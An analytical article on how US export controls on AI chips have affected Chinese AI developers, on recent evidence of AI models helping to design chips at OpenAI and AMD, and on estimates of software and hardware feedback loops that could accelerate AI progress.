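The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, so Chinese developers provide a test of how worse or scarcer chips affect progress. The early limits were mild. Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower links between chips than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. According to Epoch AI, the United States banned the H800 in October 2023. Nvidia sold the H20 from February 2024 until the United States banned that too in April 2025. The H20 did about 15% as much arithmetic as an H100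 for about half the price, so a dollar spent on H20s bought less than a third as much arithmetic.

In 2025, the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset and China had 15%, a fivefold difference. If the leading developers' training runs differed by the same factor, the two slopes would put Chinese models 6 to 10 points behind US models on the ECI, or about five to nine months.

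The actual delay seems to be about that long or a little shorter. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put open models four months behind the best closed ones. In October, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Neither figure compares the two countries directly, because some open models are American and some Chinese models are closed.

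Chinese developers have blamed a lack of compute. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model, from December 2025, says that the model has less world knowledge than its leading rivals because it was trained with less compute. These statements are useful evidence because DeepSeek knows how much compute it has, but a company whose model falls behind also has a reason to blame its chip supply.

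Several other differences affect the gap, and they don't all work in the same direction:

| Difference | Likely effect on the gap |
|---|---|
| China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* | Wider, even without export controls |
| Huawei's software for its AI chips often malfunctions, according to IFP | Wider |
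| Developers who are behind can learn from published research and from the outputs of better models | Narrower |
| Chinese companies obtain banned chips through smuggling | Narrower |

Trade records suggest substantial chip smuggling into China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

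A gap of four to seven months after several years of controls shows that developers with much less compute can stay fairly close to leaders they can learn from, but it doesn't show how fast AI would improve if everyone had worse chips.

The size of the compute gap matters less than whether it grows. Chinese developers would stay about the same distance behind if they always had a fifth of the compute, but they should fall further behind if their share shrinks every year. IFP estimated that without exports or smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much AI compute from 2026 production as China. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would cut that to less than seven times. Semafor reported in December 2025 that the government would allow H200 exports, which makes a widening gap less certain.

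### AI that helps to design chips

So far, better chips have led to better AI. AI can also improve chips, and OpenAI has published some of the first detailed evidence that it does.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had improved parts of AMD's main graphics chip by up to 14% on a measure that combines power, performance and area. A gain can mean that a circuit is faster, draws less power or takes up less of the chip. The models rewrote the code that describes the circuits and used chip-design software from Synopsys to check that each circuit still did the same job. OpenAI describes the result as about a year's progress in less than five months. For AMD's next main processor, the gains were below 10%.

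AMD has included some of the changes in a design it has sent for manufacturing, which suggests that it trusts them. But the 14% improvement is a best case from a company that sells the models, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* repeats the figure without an independent test. Customers can't yet buy the improved chip.

If the whole 14% became better price-performance, larger training runs would add 0.5 to 0.9 points on the ECI, or two to three weeks of progress. Repeating the gain would matter more. If designers achieved a 14% gain every five months instead of every year, and nothing else changed, chips would improve about 20% faster each year. That would add 0.7 to 1.2 points a year through training, making AI progress 5–8% faster. Nobody knows whether designers could sustain that pace, because the easiest savings may come first.

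OpenAI's Jalapeño chip is better evidence because it has been built. OpenAI estimates that changes proposed by its models cut the area of the basic circuits by about 13% in one main part of the chip and 10% in another. It has confirmed that the circuits work in finished chips. Ho told Tom's Hardware that the team started from nothing and went from first code to tape-out in nine months. He expects AI to speed up other chip design projects too, though they won't necessarily be that fast.

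The team made the work easier by avoiding difficult features such as stacked processors. The first version may have left room for improvement, since a revised one reportedly does up to 25% more work per watt. Although the chip was designed quickly, it still had to be tested and deployed. OpenAI was running test chips by June 2026, but according to Tom's Hardware it expected only small deployments late that year and a broader rollout in 2027.

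Saving nine months of design time is a one-time gain. If every future chip arrived nine months earlier but the yearly improvement stayed at 49%, the chips developers had at any given time would be about 35% better. Larger training runs would then add a one-time 1 to 2 points. Ho doubts that OpenAI will do such fast projects one after another, because the underlying technology won't be ready. He doesn't want to make a chip only 2% better than the last, since "it's not worth it to change a fleet".

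OpenAI also tested how chip-design skill changes between models, using two open-source processors that are tiny compared with an AI chip. Each model had to make the processor carry out more instructions per second, and any design that failed a correctness check scored zero. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest model, had the highest average score on both processors. All the models did better when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved an existing one, but OpenAI notes that designing from requirements let them leave out features the test didn't reward.

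### Three feedback loops

Davidson and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all of this work. They distinguish three feedback loops through which better AI could help produce even better AI. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other programs. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, so the same factories make better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more factories, along with the mines and machines that supply them.

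| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would keep accelerating | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 10¹³-fold |
| Chip technology | Many months to change factories and produce enough chips | About 65% | A further 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build factories | About 80% | A further 10⁵-fold on Earth |

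A loop keeps accelerating if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result, because each doubling then takes less time than the last. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each past doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced about five doublings of performance per dollar. They expect a smaller return if only the thinking increases, because hardware research also needs laboratories and equipment. They also expect the return to shrink as chips approach physical limits. For software and chip technology together, they put the chance of acceleration at about 75%.

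The odds apply only if AI has already taken over the work and regulation or conflict doesn't hold it back. They are judgments based on a few historical trends, and small changes in the estimated returns could change them a lot. Today's evidence also comes from work that is far from fully automated. Skilled engineers directed the work on Jalapeño at OpenAI, and AMD depends on factories that AI doesn't run.

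Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies can see their own workflows and generate their own training data, and a computer can often check the results. Chip research would take longer to automate, because chip researchers learn many of their skills from one another and have to test new hardware in the physical world. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate factory construction last, because it also requires capable robots.

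The delays make a large difference. Suppose that each cycle of a feedback loop doubles effective compute, and that a cycle takes three months for software, a year for chip technology and three years for chip production. After three years, software improvements would have multiplied effective compute by 4,096, chip technology by eight and chip production by two. A real software loop would probably slow down as the easy improvements ran out, and hardware would then matter more.

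Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes mathematically that growth can approach infinity by a fixed date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. AI would therefore have to speed up chip manufacturing and factory construction, as well as chip design.
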